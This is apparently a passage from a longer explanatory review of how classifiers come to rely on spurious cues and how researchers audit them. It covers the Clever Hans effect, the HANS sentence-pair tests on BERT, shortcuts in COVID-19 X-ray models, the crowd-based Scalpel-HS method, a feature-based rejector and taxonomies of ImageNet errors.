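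Editing the pictures confirmed the tag's effect. Cutting the tag out of a horse photograph stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse, but hardly changed the network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow made the Fisher vector classifier label the picture "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps, because they show that adding or removing the tag changes the Fisher vector classifier's output.

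The neural network had its own fault, in that it used padding at the edges of pictures to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so the developers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. Aeroplane photographs usually have sky at the border, so their padding was plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem, and found it only when the clustering separated the aeroplane maps into distinct groups.

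### Models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a *foundation model*, which has learned from a very large collection to turn each picture into a list of numbers. Pictures that the model treats as similar get similar lists, and the developer trains a small classifier on these lists. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong reasons in foundation models trained without class labels. A fault in such a model could affect every classifier built on it.

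They measured the similarity of two pictures by multiplying the lists of numbers representing them, entry by entry, and adding up the results. An extension of relevance propagation then divided this similarity among pairs of patches, one from each picture. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with their captions, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar largely because both had a text logo in the corner. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the trucks. In pictures of fish, all three responded to the people rather than the fish.

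Kauffmann and colleagues then trained classifiers on top of these models to distinguish eight types of truck and 16 types of fish. They tested the classifiers on the original pictures and on sets of pictures in which the cue no longer helped. To make these sets, they added a logo to every truck picture, and for fish they kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, with an ordinary network trained on labelled data for comparison.

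| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy to the logo, as the maps had suggested. When the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, the classifier scored 85.0 per cent even with the logos. The fish results fit the maps less well, and suggest that an attribution can point to a cue that makes little difference to accuracy. CLIP had focused on faces, but it lost only 2.7 points, compared with 2.0 for the network trained with labels, and most of its loss may be because these pictures were harder.

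Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults more to the training methods than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is enough to match them. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, so any writing in a picture helps. If Kauffmann and colleagues are right, removing mislabelled or marked pictures from the training data will not be enough to correct the faults.

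They also examined a simple program that flags a product as defective if its picture differs too much from pictures of sound ones. The attributions showed that part of the score came from fine grain in the background. The researchers then replaced the crude method used to shrink the pictures with a better one, which smoothed the grain away. All the scores fell, and the share of defective products that the program missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. The change barely affected a version of the program that blurred every picture first.

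### Sentence pairs that share their words

A person can spot a logo in a map more easily than a cue that lies in the relation between two sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. They therefore guessed what the cue might be and wrote cases in which it would fail.

"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A classifier could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that the first sentence contains every word of the second. If the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", the words still match but the second sentence no longer follows. A classifier that relies on matching words will get the first pair right and the second wrong.

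McCoy and colleagues tested three such rules of thumb, or heuristics, with HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The heuristic gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half, the contrary cases. The table includes the results for BERT, which was one of the best language models for this task at the time.

| Heuristic: a sentence implies... | Contrary case | BERT, ordinary cases | BERT, contrary cases |
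|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT had trained on MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs, and scored 84 per cent on MNLI's ordinary test. Three other designs scored 67 to 77 per cent on that test and no more than 11 per cent on any group of contrary cases. Guessing would score 50 per cent on HANS, so the classifiers were making a systematic error, nearly always answering that the second sentence followed.

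The contrary cases are somewhat hard for people too. Crowd workers scored 76 per cent on a sample of HANS, and three linguists scored 97. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed from the first, so their mistakes probably did not come from the same heuristics.

The classifiers had few training examples from which to learn anything better than the word-overlap heuristic. MNLI's training set has 2,158 pairs that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation and the second doesn't, so a classifier could classify them correctly with another crude rule about negation.

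These counts also limit what HANS can show about ordinary decisions. Only about 0.6 per cent of the training pairs have a first sentence that contains every word of the second. If the share is similar in the ordinary test set, strict overlap could have decided very few of BERT's correct answers there. Looser forms of overlap, which HANS doesn't measure, may have influenced many more.

McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT with 30,000 extra sentence pairs like those in HANS, after which it got almost all of HANS right. In another test, they left out the pairs in which a passive first sentence implies the second, but kept those in which it doesn't. BERT then got every pair of the omitted kind wrong. They suspect it had learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence, which would mean the retraining had replaced one bad rule with another.

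HANS is now mostly of historical interest for large language models, but not for BERT. When Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT in the ordinary way, it still averaged only 9.5 per cent on the contrary word-overlap cases, with large differences between training runs. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 82 per cent on HANS without seeing any solved examples, compared with 52 per cent for their own BERT classifiers. GPT-4o scored 91 per cent on MNLI. The 82 per cent covers ordinary and contrary cases together, so it does not show how many of the errors came from word overlap.

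In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The models did rather poorly on HANS without solved examples in the prompt, and even one example helped considerably. The researchers also trained two models themselves and found almost no sign that HANS had been in the training text, so memory is an unlikely explanation for high scores there. The solved examples may have taught the models the format of the task, or shown them that shared words were no guide to the answer.

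A model can also score better on contrary cases for the wrong reason. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the text, its HANS score rose from 82 to 87 per cent, but its MNLI score fell from 91 to 75. They concluded that the diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording and made the model more inclined to answer that one sentence did not follow from the other. That inclination helps on sentence pairs designed to look alike.

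More recent models still do surprisingly well when much of the evidence is missing. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted the nouns from MNLI and found that GPT-4o kept 56 per cent of its margin over guessing and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49 per cent. These figures correct for the models' tendency to favour one answer when the nouns are missing. The models may be using cues in the remaining words or remembering the original sentence pairs. Some answers may also be legitimate, since verbs and negations can settle whether two sentences conflict even when it isn't clear who they are about.

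### Chest X-rays and other scans

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported systems that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such systems relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease, and failed at new hospitals. They blamed the developers' method of collecting training data, which they considered almost ideal for teaching shortcuts.

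Kauffmann and colleagues simulated conditions early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when scans of infected patients were scarce. All their COVID-19 scans came from a small collection on GitHub, while nearly all their scans without COVID-19 came from an older collection at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, and tested it on 70 scans with COVID-19 and 70 without.

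The classifier scored 88.6 per cent, counting the two classes equally. It correctly labelled all 45 NIH scans as free of COVID-19, but wrongly labelled 40 per cent of the 25 COVID-free GitHub scans as positive. On the GitHub scans alone, it scored 75.2 per cent.

A rule that labelled every GitHub scan "COVID-19" would score about 82 per cent on the full test, getting all 70 positive scans and 45 of the 70 negative ones right. On the GitHub scans alone it would score 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The real classifier did better than that, so it had learned something besides the source of the scan. But it could have gained most of its apparent advantage over guessing without any medical knowledge.

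The attributions pointed to one possible cue. PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar because both had text-like annotations, and Kauffmann and colleagues think this explains the false alarms. That is plausible, since the GitHub scans without COVID-19 may carry similar text. But the attributions show why a foundation model treats two scans as similar, which is only indirect evidence about the classifier on top of it. The truck experiment is more convincing because the researchers changed the cue itself.

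Tests at new hospitals exposed flaws in the COVID-19 systems, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that a test on outside data is not enough to show that a system relies on disease. The same cue can be present at the new hospital. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes software for finding shortcuts in medical images, lists chest drains as a documented cue for a collapsed lung. Drains are a common treatment for that condition, so a patient who has one has usually already been diagnosed. A classifier that relies on drains could do well at many hospitals and still miss the patients who most need a diagnosis.

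Classifiers can also use cues that are less visible than a drain. According to *RoentMod*, which presents a tool for altering chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, classifiers can accurately estimate a patient's age, sex and body size from a scan. An enlarged heart is more common in older people, so a classifier can improve its accuracy by giving higher scores to patients who look old. This association probably holds at most hospitals, in which case tests on outside data would confirm the classifier's accuracy without revealing that it relies on age. Whether age is a right reason depends on the standard one applies. Doctors consider a patient's age too, but they know they are doing so. A doctor who adjusts the classifier's output for age, without knowing that it already reflects age, will count the same fact twice. The classifier is also more likely to give too low a score to a young patient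 with an enlarged heart.

Auditors can also hide part of a scan. If a network can still diagnose a lung disease with the lungs covered, the rest of the image must contain a clue that a network can learn. *Mask of Truth* reports this kind of test on chest X-rays and on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect glaucoma. The X-ray results were strong evidence of shortcuts. However, a network that succeeds on covered scans may not use the same clue when the lungs are visible.

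The eye photographs were harder to interpret. Performance on the masked pictures gave no sign of a shortcut, but the researchers point out that attributions could not rule one out either. An attribution map may highlight the correct part of the eye even if the network uses the wrong feature there. The same limitation applies to any cue in the same place in the image as the real evidence, including a difference in anatomy between groups of patients.

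Another approach is to audit the data before training a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", networks that each respond to one kind of cue. If a detective can tell scans with COVID-19 from scans without it, the two groups differ in that cue. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections assembled by medical professionals. This check is quick and needs no attributions, but a classifier may ignore a cue in its data, as the dog classifier ignored the clock. The other three collections could also contain cues that no detective was built to find.

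### What each kind of proof misses

Attributions are the most useful of these methods when nobody suspects a particular cue. They led to the horse tag and the blue padding, which nobody had thought to test. But a person still has to look at the highlighted area and recognise what is wrong with it, which is difficult when the cue isn't confined to one area. Sharpness, for example, affects a whole X-ray, so a map can't outline it. Saliency maps were similarly unreliable for a blurred background in the experiments with planted cues. Even a clear map only suggests that the classifier uses a cue, and someone still has to edit the cue and check whether the output changes.

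Contrary test cases don't require maps, and they show how serious the fault is. BERT got only 4 per cent of one group of sentences right, which leaves little doubt that something is wrong. However, as with the tests of legal conditions, someone must guess the cue before writing the cases, and a classifier may fail them for some other reason. McCoy and colleagues interpreted the failures on HANS as a sign that the classifiers had adopted the heuristics. The balanced design of HANS supports this interpretation. The classifiers did so well on the half where the heuristics give the right answer that unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain their failures on the other half.

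Testing on outside data can reveal a fault that nobody has guessed and no map shows. But a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the cue the classifier relied on, and it may simply result from poorer scans or sicker patients. Steady accuracy is even weaker evidence, because cues such as drains and signs of age are found everywhere. If the source of each scan was recorded, an auditor can sometimes learn as much by dividing the existing test data by source, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the GitHub scans.

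All these methods mainly find the cues that their users are equipped to find. A search that counts single words cannot detect a cue in the relation between two sentences, as Ravuru and Srivastava note. Clustering finds habits common enough to form a group, so it will probably miss a cue that affects only a handful of pictures. Combining methods helps, and the horse audit is convincing largely because the maps and the edits agreed.

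None of these audits gives the share of a classifier's correct answers that rest on wrong reasons. To estimate that share, an auditor would have to take a random sample of decisions and establish the reason for each. But auditors usually look where they expect problems, and researchers are probably more likely to publish an audit that finds some. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the source tag, but horses were one class of 20, and many photographs without the tag showed hurdles. To produce a count for the whole classifier, someone would have to decide, picture by picture, whether a hurdle is acceptable evidence for a horse.

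## Human judgements of what a model should have learned

An audit can show that a classifier relied on a copyright tag, but showing which evidence it overlooked is much harder, because a saliency map doesn't identify that evidence. Someone first has to specify what the classifier should have used. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues paid several hundred people online to do this for photographs of rooms, and paid others to describe what the classifier had used. They designed their method, Scalpel-HS, to find and explain unknown unknowns, the errors that a classifier makes with high confidence.

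### Where confident errors collect

Checking a classifier's least confident outputs can reveal many errors, but not those it makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) proposes searching for these confident errors in groups. In its example, the training pictures show black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so a classifier may learn nothing else, and it will then confidently call a white dog a cat. It will make the same mistake with other white dogs, so finding one such error can help a developer find the others.

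Their method, UUB, takes all the inputs that the classifier has confidently put in one class and divides them into groups with similar features and similar confidence. At each step it draws a random input from one group and asks a person for the true label. It favours groups where earlier draws turned up errors, but sometimes tries the others. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on systems whose owners keep the details secret. It assumes that the errors cluster and that the recorded features can describe the clusters. Each group comes with a short description of what its members have in common, which can help a developer guess at the cause of the errors, but UUB doesn't examine what the classifier based its decisions on.

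### What the workers do

Scalpel-HS also searches in groups, and adds the two kinds of human judgement:

1. A program makes a *scene graph* of each picture, which is a list of the objects in it and the relations between them, such as a sink next to an oven.
2. SmoothGrad, a gradient-based attribution method, produces a saliency map of the classifier's decision.
3. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers that reflects both its appearance and its scene graph. Another program divides the pictures into groups and picks a representative of each.
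4. Some workers specify what the classifier should know about the representative pictures.
5. Other workers describe what it really knows about the same pictures.
6. The two descriptions yield an added or a missing concept for each error, and the result is extended to the rest of the group.

The grouping in step 3 has a simple aim. If *f*ᵢ is the list of numbers for picture *i*, the distance between two pictures is

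*d*(*i*, *j*) = 1 − *f*ᵢ · *f*ⱼ / (‖*f*ᵢ‖ ‖*f*ⱼ‖),

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. Given a budget of, say, 300 pictures, the program looks for the 300 representatives that make the total distance from every picture to its own representative as small as possible. Checking every combination would take too long, so it settles for a good approximate answer.

In the should-know task, workers first correct the scene graph, because the program that makes these graphs classifies only 33 per cent of objects and 59 per cent of relations correctly. They rate each concept from 1 to 20 for its relevance to identifying the room, and add any that the program missed. They then select the smallest set of concepts that is enough to identify the room. This set resembles a sufficient reason for a classifier's decision, but the workers rely on their experience of rooms, and the set is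 not guaranteed to be sufficient.

In the really-knows task, workers draw boxes round the objects that the saliency map highlights, name them, and note their attributes, such as colour, and any relations between them. They also rate how relevant each object is to the room. Comparing the two sets of answers reveals an added concept, like the sofa in the conference room, or a missing one, like the oven in the kitchen. Scalpel-HS then predicts that other pictures in the same group were misclassified for the same reason if the classifier's confidence in them is above a threshold.

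### An experiment with planted gaps

Nobody knows the true cause of an ordinary error, so Sharifi Noorian and colleagues introduced some causes themselves. They trained two standard networks, ResNet and DenseNet, on 60,000 photographs from the Places collection. The photographs showed nine types of indoor scene, including kitchens, bathrooms, dorm rooms and hospital rooms. They tested both networks on other Places photographs and on a separate collection, MIT67.

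They planted the faults by resampling the training pictures. To cause false positives, they kept a concept in one class and removed it from all the others. If people appear only in kindergartens, for example, a network will tend to label any room with a person in it "kindergarten". To cause false negatives, they removed a concept from one class and kept it in the others, for example by leaving out all kitchens with ovens. They planted three false-positive faults and six false-negative ones. They took overfitting during training as confirmation that the networks had learned the faults, which is a weak check because a network can overfit without relying on the planted concept.

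The planted faults also don't fit the categories very neatly. One false-positive fault was the bed in a bedroom, which most people would consider an excellent reason for the label. A network that calls a dorm room a bedroom because of its bed has failed to learn that other rooms have beds too. With ResNet, this fault accounted for 618 of the 1,115 planted false positives on Places and 545 of the 716 on MIT67.

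The false negatives have the opposite problem. If dorm rooms in the training data have sofas and living rooms don't, a network may learn that a sofa indicates a dorm room. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues record one such error as ⟨Living Room, (−) sofa, Dorm Room⟩, but they note that the sofa also produced the false positive for "dorm room". In that case the network did use the sofa, but as evidence for the wrong room.

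Workers annotated 300 pictures from each collection, with 300 workers for each task. The table compares Scalpel-HS with UUB, generally the best of the earlier methods. *Precision* is the share of flagged pictures that were confident errors, and *recall* is the share of all confident errors that the method flagged. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Type of error, network and pictures | UUB: precision, recall | UUB: F1 | Scalpel-HS: precision, recall | Scalpel-HS: F1 |
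|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive, ResNet, Places | 0.629, 0.378 | 0.472 | 0.855, 0.522 | 0.648 |
| False positive, ResNet, MIT67 | 0.755, 0.383 | 0.509 | 0.915, 0.465 | 0.616 |
| False positive, DenseNet, Places | 0.617, 0.394 | 0.480 | 0.874, 0.716 | 0.787 |
| False positive, DenseNet, MIT67 | 0.702, 0.282 | 0.402 | 0.766, 0.521 | 0.620 |
| False negative, ResNet, Places | 0.551, 0.634 | 0.589 | 0.711, 0.525 | 0.604 |
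| False negative, ResNet, MIT67 | 0.480, 0.376 | 0.422 | 0.653, 0.435 | 0.522 |
| False negative, DenseNet, Places | 0.553, 0.649 | 0.597 | 0.577, 0.678 | 0.624 |
| False negative, DenseNet, MIT67 | 0.456, 0.271 | 0.340 | 0.704, 0.364 | 0.480 |

Scalpel-HS had the higher F1 in every row. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report an average improvement of 31 per cent. The improvement averages about 44 per cent for false positives and 18 per cent for false negatives, and it was under 5 per cent for the Places false negatives with either network. The gain was therefore smaller for missing concepts, even though the should-know task was meant to identify them.

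They also say that Scalpel-HS did best on every metric, but their table has two exceptions, both for ResNet's false negatives. On Places, UUB found more of the errors, with a recall of 0.634 against 0.525 for Scalpel-HS. On MIT67, a method that picks the pictures least like the training data had slightly higher precision, 0.663 against 0.653. The second exception may be a copying mistake, since the table gives that method exactly the same three scores for DenseNet's false positives.

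These scores measure how well a method finds errors, but a method can find an error without identifying its cause. So Sharifi Noorian and colleagues also measured how well Scalpel-HS recovered each planted fault in ResNet.

| Planted concept and class | Places: errors | Places: F1 | MIT67: errors | MIT67: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added: person, kindergarten | 488 | 0.710 | 158 | 0.562 |
| Added: bed, bedroom | 618 | 0.753 | 545 | 0.465 |
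| Added: chair, conference room | 9 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.0 |
| Missing: oven, kitchen | 45 | 0.441 | 330 | 0.539 |
| Missing: sink, bathroom | 60 | 0.355 | 90 | 0.566 |
| Missing: wine glass, dining room | 162 | 0.668 | 166 | 0.440 |
| Missing: sofa, living room | 98 | 1.000 | 76 | 0.619 |
| Missing: woman at table, conference room | 16 | 0.129 | 207 | 0.080 |
| Missing: boy wearing shirt, kindergarten | 47 | 0.116 | 66 | 0.592 |

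They count every fault as exposed except the chair on MIT67. That is generous, because for the woman at the table the method found only about 5 per cent of the 207 errors on MIT67, and most of its flags were wrong. On Places, the method did badly on the two concepts that involve a relation, perhaps because the scene-graph program often gets relations wrong.

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues measured the workers' contribution by running the method with neither human task, with the really-knows task alone, and with both. With 300 annotated pictures, using both tasks improved precision by 26 per cent and recall by 10 per cent compared with using neither. Adding the should-know task to the really-knows task improved each by about 5 per cent. So asking people what the classifier should know helped, but most of the gain in precision came from asking what it had used. They report no test of whether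 a 5 per cent difference could be due to chance.

Scalpel-HS also found errors that nobody had planted. ResNet labelled some hospital rooms "bathroom", apparently because of a sink and a counter, and some conference rooms "kitchen" after missing the chairs at the table. These explanations are plausible and a developer could act on them, but there is no known answer to check them against.

### Refusing decisions made from the wrong features

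If people can specify what a classifier should use, a second program could reject any decision based on something else. Chen (2022) built such a program, SceneRejector, for a master's thesis at Delft, *Towards a Safer and More Reliable Selective Classifier*. The usual approach rejects outputs with confidence below some threshold, which lets confident errors through.

Chen first made a list of relevant objects for each type of room. Chen included an object if the Scalpel-HS workers had rated it above 10 out of 20, or if it was distinctive of that room in the pictures. The second criterion undermines the purpose of the list, because a spurious cue is also distinctive of its class in the data. The list for bedrooms includes "cats" and "banner".

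The program then identifies the objects the classifier used by drawing boxes round the red and orange areas of the saliency map and matching them with the boxes from an object detector. The rejector is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about which listed objects were highlighted. For each type of planted fault, it learned from 225 correct decisions, which Chen labelled "accept", and 225 wrong ones, labelled "reject", with a fifth held back for testing.

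These labels leave out one of the three categories. A decision that was correct for a wrong reason was labelled "accept", so the rejector learned to predict whether the answer was correct, and could learn to accept decisions based on a wrong reason that usually gives the right answer. Chen acknowledges this and says that a correct "kitchen" label should still be rejected if the map highlights only a chair.

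An early version of the rejector also relied on a shortcut. Chen had included the true room type among its inputs, and for some room types most of the classifier's decisions were wrong. The rejector learned to reject every decision about those rooms, whatever the map highlighted. After Chen removed the room type from the inputs, the rejector's decisions depended less on it.

Chen compared the methods by their *value*. A correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. If ρ is the share of answers refused and α the accuracy of the accepted ones, the average value is

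*V* = (1 − ρ)(α − *k*(1 − α)).

Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 pictures right, and each error loses four times the value that a correct answer gains. Accepting every answer has a value of 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0. If a rejector discards 12 wrong answers and 8 correct ones, accuracy on the other 80 rises to 90 per cent, and the value is 0.8 × (0.9 − 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. Discarding some correct answers can therefore be worthwhile when errors carry a large penalty.

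The same reasoning gives the best confidence threshold. An answer with confidence *c* is worth accepting if *c* − *k*(1 − *c*) is positive, that is, if *c* is above *k*/(*k* + 1), or 80 per cent in the example. This works only if the classifier is *calibrated*, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. When the confidence is unreliable, a rejector that uses features should do better than a threshold.

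Chen presents eight representative cases, four types of room for each type of planted fault. A threshold tuned on 300 other pictures was best in five cases, and combining it with SceneRejector was best in three. SceneRejector alone was never best, although it beat a confidence threshold in some comparisons, such as for dining rooms with the false-negative faults. It generally improved on accepting every prediction once the penalty for an error was high enough, but in some cases that penalty would have had to be more than ten times the value of a correct answer.

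The test of the rejector was probably unfair. Chen had turned the nine-way task into separate yes-or-no tasks, such as "bedroom or not". If the original classifier labels a kitchen as a kindergarten, the answer to "bedroom or not" is still correct, so many of the planted errors disappeared. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from almost 0.4 to mostly below 0.1, which left few confident errors for a feature-based rejector to catch.

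SceneRejector tended to add more value where calibration was worse, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.52 depending on the comparison. But with only 13 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Chen's experiment therefore provides little evidence that feature-based rejection helps most with badly calibrated classifiers, although the idea is reasonable.

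Between 14 and 46 per cent of the decisions that SceneRejector refused were correct. Some of these may have been right for the wrong reasons, and SceneRejector was designed to refuse such decisions. Nobody labelled the reasons, so the experiment doesn't show which refusals were mistakes.

### Pictures that people find unusual

People can also look for gaps before any particular classifier has failed. An *atypical* image shows its subject in an unusual form or setting, and training data often contain few such images. *From Recognition to Understanding* (Sharifi Noorian, 2025) gives the example of a truck with an open road painted on its back, which a self-driving car might misread.

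*Perspective* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for finding atypical images. The researchers began with 117,000 photographs in 23 classes, such as canoe, bird and firefighter, and used two automatic filters to pick the 10,000 most likely to be atypical. Six of the researchers judged 6,000 of these, and crowd workers judged the rest. Together they identified 1,925 as atypical.

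A picture that looks unusual to a person may be common in the data, so the tool shows each picture beside random and representative pictures of the same class and the most similar pictures from any class. The researchers tested four versions of the display with 50 workers each. The version with all three types of comparison had the best average accuracy on atypical pictures, but the differences in precision and recall were not statistically significant. The researchers nevertheless write in their discussion that workers did "significantly better". Each worker judged only six pictures, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

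The researchers also compiled 20 reasons why a picture might be atypical and applied them to a random sample of 220 pictures. More than one reason could apply to a picture. The object was in an unusual context in 60 per cent of the sample, and in 29 per cent the context was more like that of another class. The medium was unusual in 36 per cent, as with a bird that appears only in a photograph someone is holding.

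Atypical pictures were harder for classifiers too. Three networks adapted to these classes labelled 56 to 64 per cent of the typical pictures correctly, but only 23 to 43 per cent of the atypical ones. Human judgement can therefore help predict where a classifier will fail, though the networks also mislabelled many typical pictures.

However, a model can rely on the wrong evidence even when the picture is typical. Using saliency maps, Sharifi Noorian and colleagues found that one network recognised canoes by the surrounding water and used the canoe itself only when there was no water. This reliance on water also led it to classify a surfer as a canoe. These examples were picked out by eye, and the researchers do not report how often the network's evidence agreed with the human judgement.

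One picture labelled "firefighter" showed a small helicopter against a background of smoke. The annotators had marked it as atypical because it had no fire engine or visible firefighter, but the network classified it correctly, apparently from the smoke. The researchers propose that annotators could study a model's reasoning before judging which pictures are unusual. That might help them predict the model's errors, but their judgements would then be a poor standard for assessing its reasons. The network also seems to have relied on smoke in another picture, which it labelled "firefighter" when the correct label was "smile".

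### How far the judgements can be trusted

All of this depends on people agreeing about what a classifier should know. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues checked a random sample of the Scalpel-HS answers and found them satisfactory, but report no measure of agreement between workers. Judging by the pay and the hourly rate, each worker spent about seven minutes on the study, enough for careful work on only a few pictures. For the *Perspective* categories, the researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they had disagreed. Chen checked the lists of relevant objects alone and acknowledges that this may have introduced personal bias.

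Even careful workers may choose different sets of concepts, because more than one set can be sufficient to identify a room. One worker might identify a kitchen by its oven, and another by its counter and sink. If the comparison uses only the first worker's answer, a network that relied on the counter and sink will appear to have missed the oven, even though its evidence was sufficient. It would be fairer to collect several sufficient sets and call a concept missing only if the network used none of them in full.

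Nearly everyone can recognise a kitchen, so expertise matters less for kitchens than for most tasks of practical importance. The same workers could not say what a classifier should know about a chest X-ray. Chen suggests that experts or other people affected by the system should choose the features in such cases. This would cost more, and experts would still have difficulty judging evidence that doctors don't normally use, as the dermatologist did. Both tasks also depend on concepts that people can name, so neither would pick up the fine grain in a background or a difference in sharpness.

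The saliency map is probably the weakest part of the method. In the tests with planted hospital tags, SmoothGrad was one of the methods that highlighted the tag even when the classifier ignored it. If a map is misleading, workers who describe it faithfully will report a concept that the network never used, and the comparison may then list a concept that the network did use as missing. Having more workers describe the same map would not correct this. Chen's automatic version adds errors because the object detector may miss an object or give it a different name. For 19 to 27 per cent of the pictures, the automatic version matched no highlighted area to any listed object.

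A map also explains the score for one class at a time, normally the class that the network chose. If the network labels a kitchen "conference room", the map shows what influenced the conference-room score. The oven may be missing from that map even if it raised the kitchen score.

A minus sign in front of "oven" can therefore reflect several faults. The network may never have learned to detect ovens, or it may detect them without connecting them to kitchens. It may also have learned both but given more weight to the chair in this picture. Other experiments have found that networks can fail to use what they have learned. Training on more pictures of kitchens with ovens would be an obvious remedy for the first two faults but might do little for the third. Comparing the kitchen scores before and after covering the oven would help to tell the faults apart. If the score falls, the network had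 probably connected ovens with kitchens to some extent, even though it gave the wrong answer.

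## Studies of errors: knowledge missing or knowledge unused

A classifier may have the relevant knowledge even when it gives a wrong label or a crowd worker reports that it missed the oven. Such an error can have at least four causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | How it might look in a photograph of a kitchen | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Concept not learned | The network can't tell an oven from any other metal box | More training pictures of ovens |
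| Learned but not used | It detects the oven, but a chair outweighs it | Different weights for what it already detects |
| Used but misread | It counts the oven as evidence for "laundry room" | Training on which rooms contain ovens |
| Label wrong or disputed | The room is both a kitchen and a dining room, and the network named the other one | A corrected label |

A network clearly lacks knowledge if it never learned a concept. It can also lack knowledge when it misreads a concept it detects, for example if it detects ovens but hasn't learned how they relate to kitchens. No knowledge is missing if the network has learned that relation but the chair outweighed the oven in its decision.

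### Checking the label first

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large network called ViT-3B had made on 20,000 ImageNet test photographs. Earlier researchers had already listed every label they considered acceptable for these photographs, so the 676 did not include the most obvious labelling disputes. A panel of five discussed any new prediction on which they disagreed, then voted. They also searched the web, and in one case confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi by recognising a bridge in the background and looking up that city's taxis.

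The panel decided that 298 of the 676 predictions (44 per cent) were correct or unclear, or that the original label was wrong. The panel sorted the other 378 into four categories.

| Category | Share of the 378 errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of two similar classes (fine-grained) | 64.0% | A wall clock, called a sundial |
| Similar object that has no ImageNet class | 14.3% | A chinchilla, called a hamster |
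| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | A desk with a monitor and mouse, called a desktop computer, with no computer in view |
| Unusual example of its class | 7.9% | A stove, called a hamper |

They rated 40.7 per cent of these errors "major", meaning obviously wrong to anyone who understood the class definitions. A second, more accurate network had a similar mix of errors.

These categories describe how the picture, the label and the prediction are related. The panel did not test what the network had used, so "spurious correlation" here means that the surroundings could explain the wrong prediction. When the network confuses two similar classes, such as wall clocks and sundials, it may not have learned the difference, or it may have learned it and given it too little weight. The review therefore separates faulty labels from real errors much better than it separates the other three causes from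 one another.

The training pictures sometimes helped explain an error. For one error involving the class "dishwasher", eight of the ten most similar training pictures showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. A network trained on such pictures could easily learn to label dirty dishes "dishwasher".

Reviewing errors by hand is slow, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to do it and applied it to 962 models. The program tries the mildest explanation first and stops at the first that fits:

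1. The predicted class means the same as the labelled one or includes it, or the picture also shows the predicted object. The prediction then counts as correct.
2. The two classes belong to the same group of easily confused classes. The researchers drew up 161 such groups by hand.
3. The picture resembles training pictures from the predicted class's group, and a second model finds that a name outside ImageNet's list fits the object best.
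4. Vasudevan and colleagues had marked the picture as an unusual example of its class.
5. The predicted class and a correct label form one of 1,019 pairs that often appear together in other pictures. The program calls this a spurious correlation. For example, a network predicted "ski" for a picture of a ski mask and mountains with no skis in it.
6. If nothing fits, the error is an unexplained failure.

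For the best models, spurious correlations explained up to 15 per cent of errors on man-made objects and were the second largest source of error the program identified there. The share was much smaller for animals and other organisms, where most errors came from confusing similar classes.

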